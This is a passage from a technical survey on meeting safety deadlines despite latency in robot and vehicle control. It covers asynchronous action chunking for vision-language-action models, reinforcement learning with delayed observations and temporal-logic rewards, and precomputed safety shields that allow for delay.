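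Tasks that need precision benefit more from fresher observations. With a latency of 50 ms and a plate moving at 0.125 m/s, continuous execution raised π₀.₅'s success at setting down the bowl from 51.5% to 70%. At 200 ms, neither asynchronous mode reliably made up for the latency in setting down or grasping. In grasping at the highest speed, 0.2 m/s, synchronous execution did slightly better than both, succeeding 32% of the time against 24% for lazy and 27.5% for continuous execution.

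Long latency can also reduce success when nothing moves quickly. At 250 ms, π₀.₅'s success with an almost stationary basket fell from 93% to 76% in both asynchronous modes, but was still 91% with synchronous execution. After the first chunk, the asynchronous modes execute only the last five of every ten actions. The model predicts these further ahead, which may make them less accurate.

Wen and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a real robot arm with MolmoAct2. With a latency of 267 ms and a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, the arm dropped a small bag into the bowl in two of five attempts with synchronous execution, four with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution. Five attempts per mode are weak evidence, but the ranking of the modes matches the simulations.

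### Choosing the execution horizon

A shorter execution horizon reduces the worst-case reaction time, but it can also make the policy perform worse. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of π₀.₅ on a real arm picking a cube off a conveyor belt. The version trained for 1,000 steps did best with H = 5, succeeding in 71.1% of attempts. The version trained for 5,000 steps did best with H = 15, at 66.7%, because it hardly moved during the first actions of each chunk. When it had to replan sooner, the images had barely changed, so it planned the same slow start again and the arm barely moved. At 20 Hz, executing 15 actions instead of 5 adds half a second to the worst-case reaction time.

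Adapting the horizon doesn't necessarily avoid this trade-off. Li and colleagues tested a method that generates 20 candidate chunks and tends to replan sooner when the model is uncertain which actions to take. It never beat the best fixed horizon. Generating the candidates increased the time to the first action from about 0.14 to 0.29 s, and uncertainty was a poor signal for replanning. Uncertainty can be low even when the object is about to move away, and the method tends to choose long horizons when uncertainty is low. A deadline calculation would therefore have to use the longest horizon the method can choose.

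### Joining one chunk to the next

Consecutive chunks may not fit together. Suppose the old chunk takes the robot's hand above an obstacle, while the new one, computed from a later image, takes it below. Both are good plans, but switching between them midway produces a violent jerk, and averaging them could steer the hand into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking, which Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several steps, and it requires no retraining. Each cycle goes as follows:

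1. While the robot executes the old chunk, the program takes the latest observation and starts a new inference.
2. It estimates L cautiously, as the longest of the recently measured delays.
3. It freezes the first L actions of the new chunk at the old chunk's values, because the robot will have executed them by the time the new chunk is ready.
4. At each refinement step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and nudges it towards agreement where the two overlap.
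5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it, continuing after the actions it has already executed.

The nudge in step 4 has full weight for the frozen actions and fades for later ones. Counting actions from zero, the weight for action i after the frozen part is

c (eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (K − H − i)/(K − H − L + 1).

In a chunk of K = 16 actions with L = 4 and H = 5, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weight is 0.71 for the fifth action and falls to 0.01 for the eleventh. The last five have no counterpart in the old chunk, so their weight is 0 and the old chunk doesn't constrain them. The method requires L ≤ H ≤ K − L so that the old chunk doesn't run out before the new one arrives.

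Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot running π₀.₅, with chunks of 50 actions and control steps of 20 ms. The tasks included lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Adding 100 or 200 ms of latency steadily slowed synchronous execution but didn't slow real-time chunking. Under the added latency, two methods that average overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

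The added latency still lengthens the reaction time to a hazard. With an execution horizon of 25 steps, which the synchronous robot used, increasing L from 6 to 16 steps raises the worst-case reaction time for asynchronous execution from 0.62 to 0.82 s. The nudge may also weaken an emergency response, since it pulls the first new actions towards a plan made before the hazard appeared. The score for these tasks reflects only completed steps and speed, so it wouldn't show either effect.

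### What happens at longer delays

Agouzoul compared real-time chunking with three later methods at delays of up to 20 control steps, or 0.4 s at 50 Hz. Training-time real-time chunking teaches the model to continue from frozen actions, which removes the extra computation during inference. VLASH gives the model the old image and an estimate of the robot's own state when the new chunk will start. A2C2 leaves the model unchanged and adds a small network that uses the latest observation to correct the action at every control step.

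The table gives approximate success rates for SmolVLA on the standard LIBERO tasks, averaged over 40 tasks.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks with no correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time real-time chunking (trained on delays up to 8 steps) | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH (trained on delays up to 16 steps) | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

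Real-time chunking did best without delay but lost most of its advantage at long delays. This seems to contradict the robot tests, where it tolerated about 16 steps, but the model, tasks and execution horizon were different. Agouzoul executed all 50 actions in each chunk, whereas Black and colleagues designed the method for H ≤ K − L. However, real-time chunking also did poorly in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator with throwing, catching and balancing tasks, where it was barely better than no correction with 30-action chunks and long delays.

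VLASH's result is an upper bound because the test supplied the robot's true future state, which a real robot can't know. A2C2 performed best at most of the delays tested in both LIBERO and Kinetix. In Kinetix, with 16-action chunks and a delay of 8 steps, it solved over 90% of tasks, compared with less than 40% without correction.

A2C2 could in principle also react to a hazard within a step or two, because its small network processes every new observation, but only if it had learned corrections large enough to turn "continue" into "stop". The LIBERO tasks don't test this, because their objects don't move by themselves. The extra network also has to run within every control step, and running it 50 times per chunk raised total computation by 75%.

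### When a chunk runs out

If a new chunk arrives L steps after its observation and the robot skips the first L actions, K − L remain. In continuous execution, they have to last until the next chunk arrives another L steps later, so the robot avoids gaps only if

K ≥ 2L.

In lazy execution, they have to last for H steps, and the condition is K ≥ H + L.

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition in *DynamicVLA*, a small VLA model that runs continuously. Its chunks contain 20 actions at 25 Hz and its latency is about 6 steps, so it easily meets the condition. On a simulated benchmark in which the arm handles moving objects, the model succeeded in 47.06% of attempts. Adding 2 or 4 steps of delay gave the same rate, which is surprising for separate tests. With 6 extra steps, which violate the condition, success fell to 44.44%, and with 8 it fell to 41.94%.

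With 4 extra steps, L is 10 and the worst-case reaction takes 20 steps, or 0.8 s, compared with 0.48 s without them. The robot could take two-thirds longer to respond to a hazard, but an engineer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the delay was harmless.

Skipping outdated actions and avoiding gaps both matter. Without continuous inference or skipping, the model's success rate was 30.27%. Skipping alone raised it to 36.11%, continuous inference alone to 39.72%, and both together to 47.06%. Real-time chunking smooths transitions but doesn't correct actions that the model planned for an earlier moment. Adding it to continuous inference without skipping made the motion slightly smoother but left success almost unchanged, at 39.83%.

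If the robot moves faster than the model planned, it uses up the chunk sooner. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, studies robots that follow a planned path at r times the planned speed. If the program requests a new chunk after the robot has used s actions of the current one, the chunk lasts only if

2rL + s ≤ K.

At double speed, the robot must also skip 2L actions, because it has covered twice as much of the path during inference. If it started from the first action, it would repeat movements and overshoot. When a chunk runs out, Chen's robot holds its position, which again assumes that stopping is safe.

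### Sending the first action early

A robot needs only the first usable action of a chunk to start reacting, but models like π₀.₅ usually put the whole chunk through ten refinement steps before releasing any of it. Lu and colleagues observed that the early actions settle sooner than the later ones, so they retrained models to finish the first action in one step. Their method, FASTER, sends this action to the robot immediately and refines the rest while the robot moves.

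On an RTX 4060, a cheaper consumer graphics card, FASTER reduced the time to the first action from 303 to 239 ms for π₀.₅ and from 400 to 129 ms for another VLA model, X-VLA. It also allowed shorter execution horizons. The worst-case reaction time calculated from these figures falls from 637 to 505 ms for π₀.₅ and from about 800 to 329 ms for X-VLA, excluding camera delay. Only X-VLA with FASTER would meet a 400 ms deadline on this card, before camera delay is added. In a table-tennis test with π₀.₅, the robot failed to respond to the ball when run synchronously, and FASTER scored highest.

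A quick first action helps only if the robot can follow it smoothly. In Li and colleagues' conveyor-belt tests, real-time chunking did as well as FASTER, although it took longer to produce its first action. A third method, which fits a smooth curve through the old and new actions, did best. These comparisons used only 15 to 20 attempts per setting.

FlashVLA (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) refines several action chunks at once, each at a different stage. Each pass through the network advances all of them by one step and completes one. With FlashVLA and a delay of one step, π₀.₅ succeeded in 97.8% of standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for ordinary synchronous execution, and the average time per action fell from 53.8 to 22.1 ms. FlashVLA also reacted 1.6 times faster than FASTER. However, when a hazard appears, the next chunk has already been mostly refined using older images, so the first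 response may be weak.

### What the success rates leave out

These studies measure whether the robot completes its task, and sometimes its speed or smoothness, but not how often it violates a safety constraint. In VLALagBench, a bowl that lands on the plate counts as a success even if the arm came too close to something on the way. In Xie and colleagues' tests on real robots, a safety check aborts the attempt if the hand is about to leave its permitted area. The attempt counts as a failure, as if the robot had dropped the object, so the success rate doesn't show how often the check stopped the robot.

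One method has a name that suggests more. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, borrow the idea of a control barrier function, which engineers normally use to keep a machine within a set of safe states. In this method, called FreeBar, the barrier instead limits the difference between consecutive chunks,

E = ½ Σ wᵢ ‖newᵢ − oldᵢ‖²,

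where the weights wᵢ are largest for the actions the robot is about to complete. During refinement, FreeBar corrects the new chunk so that E shrinks. This takes less computation than real-time chunking and worked better in Kinetix at the longest delay tested, 4 steps, with a success rate of 68.3% compared with 61.4%.

The formula doesn't include obstacles, distances or forces, so if the old chunk leads towards a person, the barrier pulls the new one in the same direction. Yu and colleagues state that their result doesn't provide the formal guarantee usually associated with control barrier functions. Protecting the person would require a separate safety filter that checks the actions against the surroundings.

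## Can training make a policy meet its deadlines despite delay?

Most of the methods for running action chunks change how a robot uses a policy's outputs. Another approach is to include the delay in training, so that the policy learns to act on old observations. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize reward. How well this works depends on the information the policy receives.

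### Why the latest observation isn't enough

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The central assumption, called the Markov property, is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the policy doesn't need earlier states and actions as input.

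Delay breaks this assumption. Suppose the car in the running example acts every 0.1 s and each observation reaches the policy two steps late. The latest observation shows the car travelling at 15 m/s, 25 m from the obstacle. If the car has kept its speed over those two steps, it is now 22 m away and can stop with 3.25 m to spare. If it has braked throughout, it is 22.12 m away at 13.8 m/s and can stop with 6.25 m to spare. The policy receives the same observation in both cases, even though the car's current position and speed differ.

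The solution is the same as for a verifier: the state has to include the actions since the observation. With a delay of two steps, the new state at step t is

xₜ = (sₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁).

When the policy chooses aₜ, the next state becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, aₜ).

Both actions in xₜ₊₁ are already known, and the probabilities of sₜ₋₁ depend only on sₜ₋₂ and aₜ₋₂, which xₜ contains. The Markov property therefore holds again, so ordinary training methods apply. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) cites proofs that an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the delayed one.

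The drawback is that a delay of k steps increases the number of states from |S| to |S| · |A|ᵏ. If the car can only brake, coast or accelerate, two steps of delay multiply the number of states by 9, and twenty steps multiply it by about 3.5 billion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes the approach as common where delays are constant or bounded and a finite memory is enough.

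The mathematics of delayed decisions dates from the 1970s. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the time a policy needs to choose an action. Training programs usually pause the simulated world during this time. Ramstedt and Pal let it continue for exactly one step, which is equivalent to a constant one-step delay, and added the current action to the state. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used training algorithm, performed worse under these conditions. It had to learn from data that a newly chosen action has no effect until the next step, and an algorithm with that fact built in performed better.

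### What training achieves under constant delay

In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) reduce the number of states by merging histories that lead to the same current state. If a machine's motion is deterministic, an old state and the actions taken since then determine its current state. The policy can then make the same decision for all histories that end in the same state, so it has no more cases to learn than it would without delay.

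Their practical method, D²HPG, uses late observations once they arrive to match each action with the state in which it took effect. It trains a policy on these pairs as if there were no delay, then trains the delayed policy to agree with that one. The table shows average scores for a simulated two-legged runner, on which SAC without delay scored 8,608.

| Training method | 5 steps of delay | 10 steps | 20 steps |
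|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with the latest observation only | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| SAC with past actions added to the state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

The policy learned nothing useful without the past actions. Adding them helped, but the benefit had almost disappeared at a delay of 20 steps. On the simpler task of balancing a pole, policies with the past actions scored 936 points at a delay of 5 steps and 932 at 10, close to the 964 without delay, but 341 at 20. These scores are averages over the whole of training, so slow learning lowers them even if the final policy is good.

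The simulated runner moves deterministically, so in theory the delay shouldn't matter, as Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*. The policy could calculate the present state from the old one. The losses in the table therefore reflect the difficulty of learning this calculation rather than information lost to the delay. When Lee and colleagues added random errors to the actions, with a standard deviation of 10% of the largest action, D²HPG kept between 65% and 84% of its score at 10 steps of delay across five tasks. Some of that loss would probably occur without delay too.

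### When the delay varies

According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025), most earlier methods assume a constant delay. Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding every action back until the longest possible delay has passed. Each action then takes effect after a fixed, known delay, but the policy always reacts as slowly as in the worst case.

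Wikman and colleagues avoid this wait with a method called ACDA. For each observation, the policy sends a grid of actions to a buffer next to the machine. Each row is for a different arrival time. If a grid computed from the observation at step 17 arrives at step 20, the buffer uses the third row and executes its actions in order until a newer grid arrives. To choose these actions, the policy must predict what the machine will do in the meantime, and it assumes that earlier grids had the same delay as the new one. ACDA works best when delays change slowly.

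The researchers recorded 100,000 delays on a university library's Wi-Fi network and replayed them in simulation, adding 5% noise to the actions so that delay would cause a loss of information. On the two-legged runner, ACDA's best score was 8,369. Two methods that always waited for the longest delay reached 3,209 and 4,159, while ordinary SAC, which ignored the delay, reached 3,325, so waiting can be worse than ignoring the delay. The results were less one-sided when the waiting methods could assume a shorter delay that the network sometimes exceeded, with ACDA scoring best in 15 of 25 tests.

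Whether a controller can always meet a deadline still depends on the longest delay. Suppose the delay is usually one step but can reach ten, and the deadline is four steps. A controller that always waits ten steps misses the deadline every time, while ACDA usually meets it but misses it whenever the delay exceeds four steps.

### Remembering when the trigger occurred

A time-bounded obligation requires memory even if there is no delay. Suppose a robot arm must stay still for two seconds after someone opens the gate to its cell. After one second it must wait, and after three seconds it may move. In both cases the gate is open and the arm is motionless, so a policy that receives only the present state can't tell them apart.

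Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, give an example in which a policy needs more than the current state to meet a deadline. A point on a line must keep visiting both the negative and the positive side, so that from any moment it reaches each side within three steps. If its last four positions, ending with the current one, were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it must return to the negative side on the next step. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it can stay where it is for now. The policy can distinguish these cases if it is given as many recent states as the temporal logic formula covers, which is four here.

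*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Networked Control with Network Delays* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2021) extends the state with both the past states needed for the signal temporal logic (STL) formula and the past actions needed to predict the present state. If the delays are constant, the method needs only an upper limit on them, not their exact values.

They tested it on a simulated two-wheeled robot that patrols two zones. From every step between 0 and 900, the robot must visit each zone within the next 99 steps. Observations take 3 steps to reach the controller, and commands take 4 steps to reach the wheels. The controller is given only an upper limit of 5 steps for each delay, so it stores 10 past actions.

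The formula covers 100 states of three numbers each, and the 10 actions have two numbers each, so the policy had 320 inputs. With that many inputs, it failed to learn. Ikemoto and Ushio then replaced the past states with the current state and one number per zone, which is highest while the robot is in the zone and falls as the time since its last visit grows. This reduced the inputs to 25, and the policy learned to satisfy the formula in most runs.

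When the researchers left out the past actions, the average reward still rose during training, but the share of runs that satisfied the formula did not. This can happen because the robot loses only one point for each step at which the last 100 states don't include both zones, but a single such step violates the formula. The robot can therefore raise its reward by making these steps much less frequent and still violate the formula in every run.

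### Rewards with clocks

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) builds clocks into the reward. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks events in a task and gives rewards as the task progresses. The paper's timed reward machine adds clocks, guards and resets, as in a timed automaton. For example, a taxi could get a reward for picking up its passenger only if a clock shows at most 14.

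The learning state consists of the environment's state, the reward machine's location and the clock readings. At each step the policy chooses an action and how long to wait before taking it, and the action itself takes one time unit. All readings above the largest constant in the guards are again treated as the same, so digital clocks, which take whole-number values, have only finitely many distinct readings. With digital clocks, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

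With real-valued waiting times, an optimal policy may not exist. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, an agent makes two moves. It loses 10 points on the first move if it doesn't wait beforehand, and 10 on the second if it has waited a full unit. Otherwise the moves earn 5 and 7 points. It also loses 1 point per unit of waiting, and γ is 0.9. An agent with digital clocks can wait 0 or 1 units, for totals of −3.7 or −4.1. With a wait of 0.1 units, the total is 11.13. The total rises toward 11.3 as the wait approaches zero, but a wait of exactly zero incurs the first-move penalty, so there is no best waiting time.

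Roy and colleagues therefore look for nearly optimal policies. One option is to divide time into smaller steps, but this quickly increases the number of states. Another is to use the regions of timed automata and consider only clock readings very close to whole numbers, since the best moment to act is usually just before or just after a guard changes. They prove that this approach gets as close to the optimum as desired if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

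They tested both kinds of clock on two small grid worlds. In one taxi task, the environment's 500 states grew to 127,500 with digital clocks and to about 23 million with the region method. Q-learning visited only 910 states in 50 s with digital clocks, and only 2,990 in 84 s with the region method. The region method often earned more reward when the task required substantial waiting.

Rewards for intermediate steps also helped. In another task, the taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within 15 more, and reach the destination within another 15. It learned the task reliably when it got a reward for each part, but not when it got a reward only for completing everything on time.

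These results don't cover inference latency. The agent chooses its waits, and the theory assumes that it acts exactly when it intends to. A policy that acts just inside a guard has almost no room for delay. If a reward machine set a braking deadline of 0.4 s and gave the car points for every metre it travelled before braking, the car would learn to brake at 0.4 s, and a delay of one millisecond would make it late. To allow for latency, an engineer would have to tighten the guard by at least the largest timing error and add the pending actions to the state.

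### What fine-tuning can and can't repair

Many robot and vehicle builders take an existing model and fine-tune it, continuing its training on their own data. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can repair only part of the damage from delay.

Suppose an output arrives k control steps after its observation. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not k, so the model still acts on observations that are at least k steps old. It can't do better than the best possible policy with that delay, however much data it gets. That policy can't do better than the best policy without delay, and does worse whenever the right action depends on something unpredictable that happens during the k steps.

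Fine-tuning can teach a model to compensate for a fixed delay. If a target on a conveyor belt moves at a constant 0.1 m/s and the delay is 0.3 s, the target is always 3 cm further along than it appears in the image. The model can learn to aim 3 cm ahead, which removes the error. This correction works only for the delay in the training data, so if the delay later rises to 0.5 s, the model aims 2 cm behind the target.

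Now suppose the belt splits, and the target turns left or right at random just after the camera takes its image. After 0.3 s it is 3 cm to one side. If the gripper tolerates an error of 2 cm, aiming at the middle always fails and aiming at one side succeeds half the time. More training data can't raise the success rate above 50%, because the image doesn't show which way the target will turn. If a faster computer cuts the delay to 0.1 s, the target is only 1 cm from the middle, and aiming there always succeeds.

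The car faces a similar problem when an obstacle appears just after an image is taken. Training can't make the policy respond sooner, but it can teach the policy to drive more slowly where obstacles are likely. With a latency of 0.485 s and a wait of 0.1 s for the next image, the car can't stop within 25 m from 15 m/s, but it can stop in 24.5 m from 14 m/s. The best policy with a delay may therefore be safe but drive more slowly than the best policy without one.

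Huang and colleagues count retraining with past actions as a change of architecture, because it changes the model's inputs. Their argument therefore doesn't contradict the results for D²HPG and ACDA, which are subject to the same limit. Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed one model's latency by 0.18% and made another 13.3% slower because its added weights ran as separate components.

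Fine-tuning doesn't always leave the delay unchanged, however. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting could learn to write less and so act sooner on the same hardware. The limit would still apply, but with a smaller k.

### Satisfying a requirement on average

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, an average over possible runs. Suppose a driving policy gets 1 point for each second it saves and loses 1,000 points for each missed braking deadline. If skipping a precaution saves 2 s per trip and causes one missed deadline in 1,000 trips, it gains 1 point per trip on average, so the optimal policy skips it. A larger penalty makes such trades rarer, but with any finite penalty, taking a small enough risk can still raise the expected reward.

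Rewards derived from an STL formula can have a similar problem. Ikemoto and Ushio start from the probability of satisfying the whole formula and, after an approximation, arrive at a reward that counts violations step by step. Their derivation drops a logarithm, which is harmless for a single run but not for an average over runs. Suppose one policy has exactly one bad step in every run, while another has none in 99% of runs and 200 in the rest. Without discounting, the first policy earns a higher reward because it averages one bad step per run instead of two, yet it never satisfies the formula, while the second satisfies it 99% of the time. Discounting adds to the distortion, since with their factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

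Their 2022 paper treats the formula as a constraint and another goal, such as low fuel use, as the objective. Training starts with the formula alone, then adds the other goal, with an adjustable weight to balance the two. This makes it harder for fuel savings to outweigh the deadline, but the policy still learns from averages over sampled runs.

Testing the finished policy, like testing latency, gives only statistical evidence. Ikemoto and Ushio measure success over 100 runs, and even if all 100 succeeded, the true failure rate could be about 3%. A guarantee has to cover every run the timing model allows, including those that never occurred in training or testing.

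## How can a shield computed in advance allow for delay?

A shield can guarantee safety without changing the policy. It checks each action against a table of safe actions before the machine executes it, and blocks or replaces any action that isn't in the table. Engineers compute the table in advance from a model of the machine and its surroundings. The safety proof depends only on the table and the model, so it applies however large or opaque the policy is, but it doesn't apply if the real machine has a delay that the model leaves out.

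### A game against the surroundings

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the computation as a game between two players. The controller picks an action, and the environment responds with any move the model permits. The controller loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even if it is really a careless pedestrian or a gust of wind, so a winning strategy avoids unsafe states whichever of the permitted moves the environment makes.

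The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards. It adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until no more can be added. The states left outside the set form the winning region. An action is safe if every possible response to it leads to a state in that region. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

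Suppose the car in the running example travels at 15 m/s and is 18 m from a stationary obstacle. It needs 18.75 m to stop, so this state is outside the winning region even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. At 20 m the car can still stop, but coasting for one step of 0.1 s would leave it 18.5 m away, so the shield blocks coasting and permits full braking. At 21 m the car could coast for one step and still stop, so the shield permits coasting. The shield intervenes only at the last possible step, which gives the policy as much freedom as possible but leaves almost no room for timing errors.

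The same game can include deadlines, because a missed deadline can be detected after a finite time. For example, the state can include the number of steps since an obstacle appeared, and a state is unsafe if more than four steps have passed without braking.

Engineers can attach a shield in two ways. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which requires a policy that can accept such a list. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

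### Shields with clocks

A shield that measures time in steps is tied to one control frequency. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from a requirement written as a timed automaton, whose clocks measure real time. It uses UPPAAL Tiga, a version of UPPAAL that solves games, to compute the safe actions for every combination of automaton location and clock reading.

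The pre-shield updates its list of allowed actions as time passes. Waiting counts as an action, so once the pre-shield removes it from the list, the policy has to take another action immediately.

Their post-shield passes on the policy's outputs unchanged as long as they are safe. If the policy produces an unsafe output, the shield replaces it and takes control. If the policy has produced nothing and waiting any longer would take the system out of the winning region, the shield takes what Bloem and colleagues call a last-chance action. For the braking deadline, the last chance comes when the clock reads exactly 0.4 s. In the model, the car therefore brakes in time even if the policy's output is late or never arrives.

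The last safe moment to brake is earlier on a real car than in the timed game, because a late report from the detector starts the shield's clock late and the shield's command takes time to reach the brakes. The game, like an ordinary timed automaton, leaves out both delays. If the shield waited until the last moment the game allows, even 0.05 s of either delay would make the car hit the obstacle.

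After taking control, a post-shield should eventually return it to the system. This is difficult because the shield observes only the system's outputs, not its internal state. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a light switch that must send signals within certain time limits. If the switch sends "off" at the wrong moment, its internal clock may or may not have restarted, so the shield can't determine when the next signal is due.

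The shield uses a set of fault models, each of which describes one way an error could have changed the system's state. It tracks all of them and discards any that are inconsistent with later outputs. It returns control once the remaining models match its own state. An engineer can require this to happen within a fixed time T, and the solver then searches for a shield that always meets this limit.

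This guarantee on recovery time applies only if the system makes a single error and one of the fault models covers it. Covering every error of a given type can take exponentially many models. If the system never resets one of its clocks, recovery from an error in that clock is impossible. A neural network that misjudges one scene may well misjudge the next, so the assumption of a single error is hard to justify for a learned policy. The safety guarantee doesn't need that assumption, so the requirement still holds if the policy keeps making errors, although the shield may never hand back control.

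### The car platoon

Bloem and colleagues tested a post-shield on a simulated platoon of cars behind a leader that accelerates and brakes at random. Every time unit, a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets each follower's acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 m/s². The policy earns more reward for shorter gaps and is penalized if a gap shrinks to 5 m or grows to 200 m. Each simulation runs for 2,000 time units or until a crash.

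| Cars | Crashes in 1,000 simulations without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a shield only after training | Reward with a shield during and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

A caption in the paper gives 10,000 simulations, but the average times before a crash fit only the 1,000 given in the text. Crashes don't rise steadily with the number of cars because each platoon size had its own policy, and the policies learned different strategies.

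No shielded platoon crashed. The shield sometimes seems to increase the reward too, partly because a crash ends the simulation early. With two cars, though, the shielded policy earned less per time unit, 0.46 compared with about 0.66 for the unshielded one. The shield keeps gaps long enough to prevent a crash even if the leader speeds up to its maximum and then brakes to a stop, which a random leader hardly ever does.

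Using the shield during training gave a lower reward for every platoon size. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that when a post-shield replaces an action, the policy may learn to associate the resulting reward with the action it chose, not the one the car executed. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) got better results from a pre-shield used during training than from a post-shield added after training, so the type of shield probably matters too.

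### When the shield's information is late

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for observations that arrive up to δ steps late. As in training with delay, the shield works with an old state and a queue of the actions taken since then. These actions determine what the car itself has done, but not what a pedestrian or another car has done, so the shield has to allow for everything they could have done.

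Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), gives a small example in which a robot moves on a grid with two forbidden cells. Each turn, the robot moves one cell or stays where it is, and then the environment may push it one cell in any direction. Observations arrive one turn late. The robot was last observed at column 3, row 4, next to a forbidden cell in column 4, and has since moved up.

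By the end of the robot's next turn, the environment will have had two pushes that the robot couldn't take into account. Not counting these pushes, the next move must therefore end at least three cells from both forbidden cells. Moving up or left achieves this, but staying put would leave the robot only two cells from a forbidden cell, and two pushes could put it there. With up-to-date information, a distance of two would be enough.

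The method extends this reasoning to longer delays:

1. Solve the game without delay to find the safe actions in every current state.
2. Add one pending action. For each old state and pending action, find all the states that could follow. The next action is safe only if it is safe in every one of them.
3. Discard every combination that leaves no safe action, and block the choices that lead to it.
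4. Add another pending action and repeat, until the queue contains δ actions.
5. For a post-shield, choose a safe replacement for each unsafe action.

If s is the last observed state and a₁ is the oldest pending action, the calculation for a delay of d steps is

safe_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = ⋂ safe_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d),

where the intersection covers every state s′ that could follow s when the machine executes a₁. Each table therefore comes from the one before it.

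This algorithm comes from *What's to Come is Still Unsure?* by Chen, Fränzle and colleagues. It can discard states early because a longer delay never helps the controller. A controller that wins with a delay of five steps could also win with three, by waiting two steps before using each observation. So if the controller cannot win from a state with a delay of three steps, it cannot win from that state with five. In the thesis's grid, the robot can still be safe in four cells near the forbidden ones with a delay of two steps, but not with three.

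Like training, a shield can't make late information arrive sooner, but it can slow the car where an obstacle may appear. If an obstacle could appear 25 m ahead at any time, the shield would have to limit the car to about 14.5 m/s, given steps of 0.1 s, a delay of four steps and a wait of up to one step for the next image.

### What each step of delay costs

As in training, the queue of pending actions makes the number of cases grow exponentially with the delay. In the car example of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, two cars approach an intersection and the shield controls one of them. The game stores each car's distance in steps of 2 m up to 100 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million states. Each car can accelerate, coast or brake, so a delay of three steps allows 27 queues and about 31 million combinations of state and queue.

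| Delay (steps) | Delay (s) | Computing time, intersection (s) | Computing time, pedestrians (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 48 | 34 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 167 | 119 |

Each extra step multiplied the computing time by about 3.5, which is close to the number of actions. At that rate, a shield for ten steps would take about 12 days. This is all computed before the drive, so during the drive the shield only has to look up the right entry.

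Steps of half a second are too long for the car in the running example, which has only 0.4 s to start braking. With steps of 0.1 s, a latency of 0.3 s would again mean a queue of three actions. But accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s changes the speed by only 0.2 m/s, which a grid of 1 m/s can't represent accurately. Making the grid five times finer for both distances and both speeds would multiply the number of states by 625, to about 19 billion combinations with the queue included. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, so this would be near the limit.

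The thesis describes a smaller shield that stores only the last few pending actions. With a delay of ten steps and three stored actions, it needs 27 queues per state instead of 59,049. It must allow for every possible value of the seven actions it doesn't store, so it can guarantee safety only in states that are at least eight steps from leaving the winning region.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA with its standard driving program, which they modified to drive more recklessly. The shields prevented collisions in every intersection scenario tested. With longer delays, they braked earlier and often switched on and off, because the other car seldom behaved as badly as the worst case they were designed to handle.

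In the pedestrian tests, the car occasionally reached states where the table contained no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the grid, even though their model deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. The car never violated the safety requirement, but the safety proof didn't cover those states. They recommend defining a fallback for them, such as braking.

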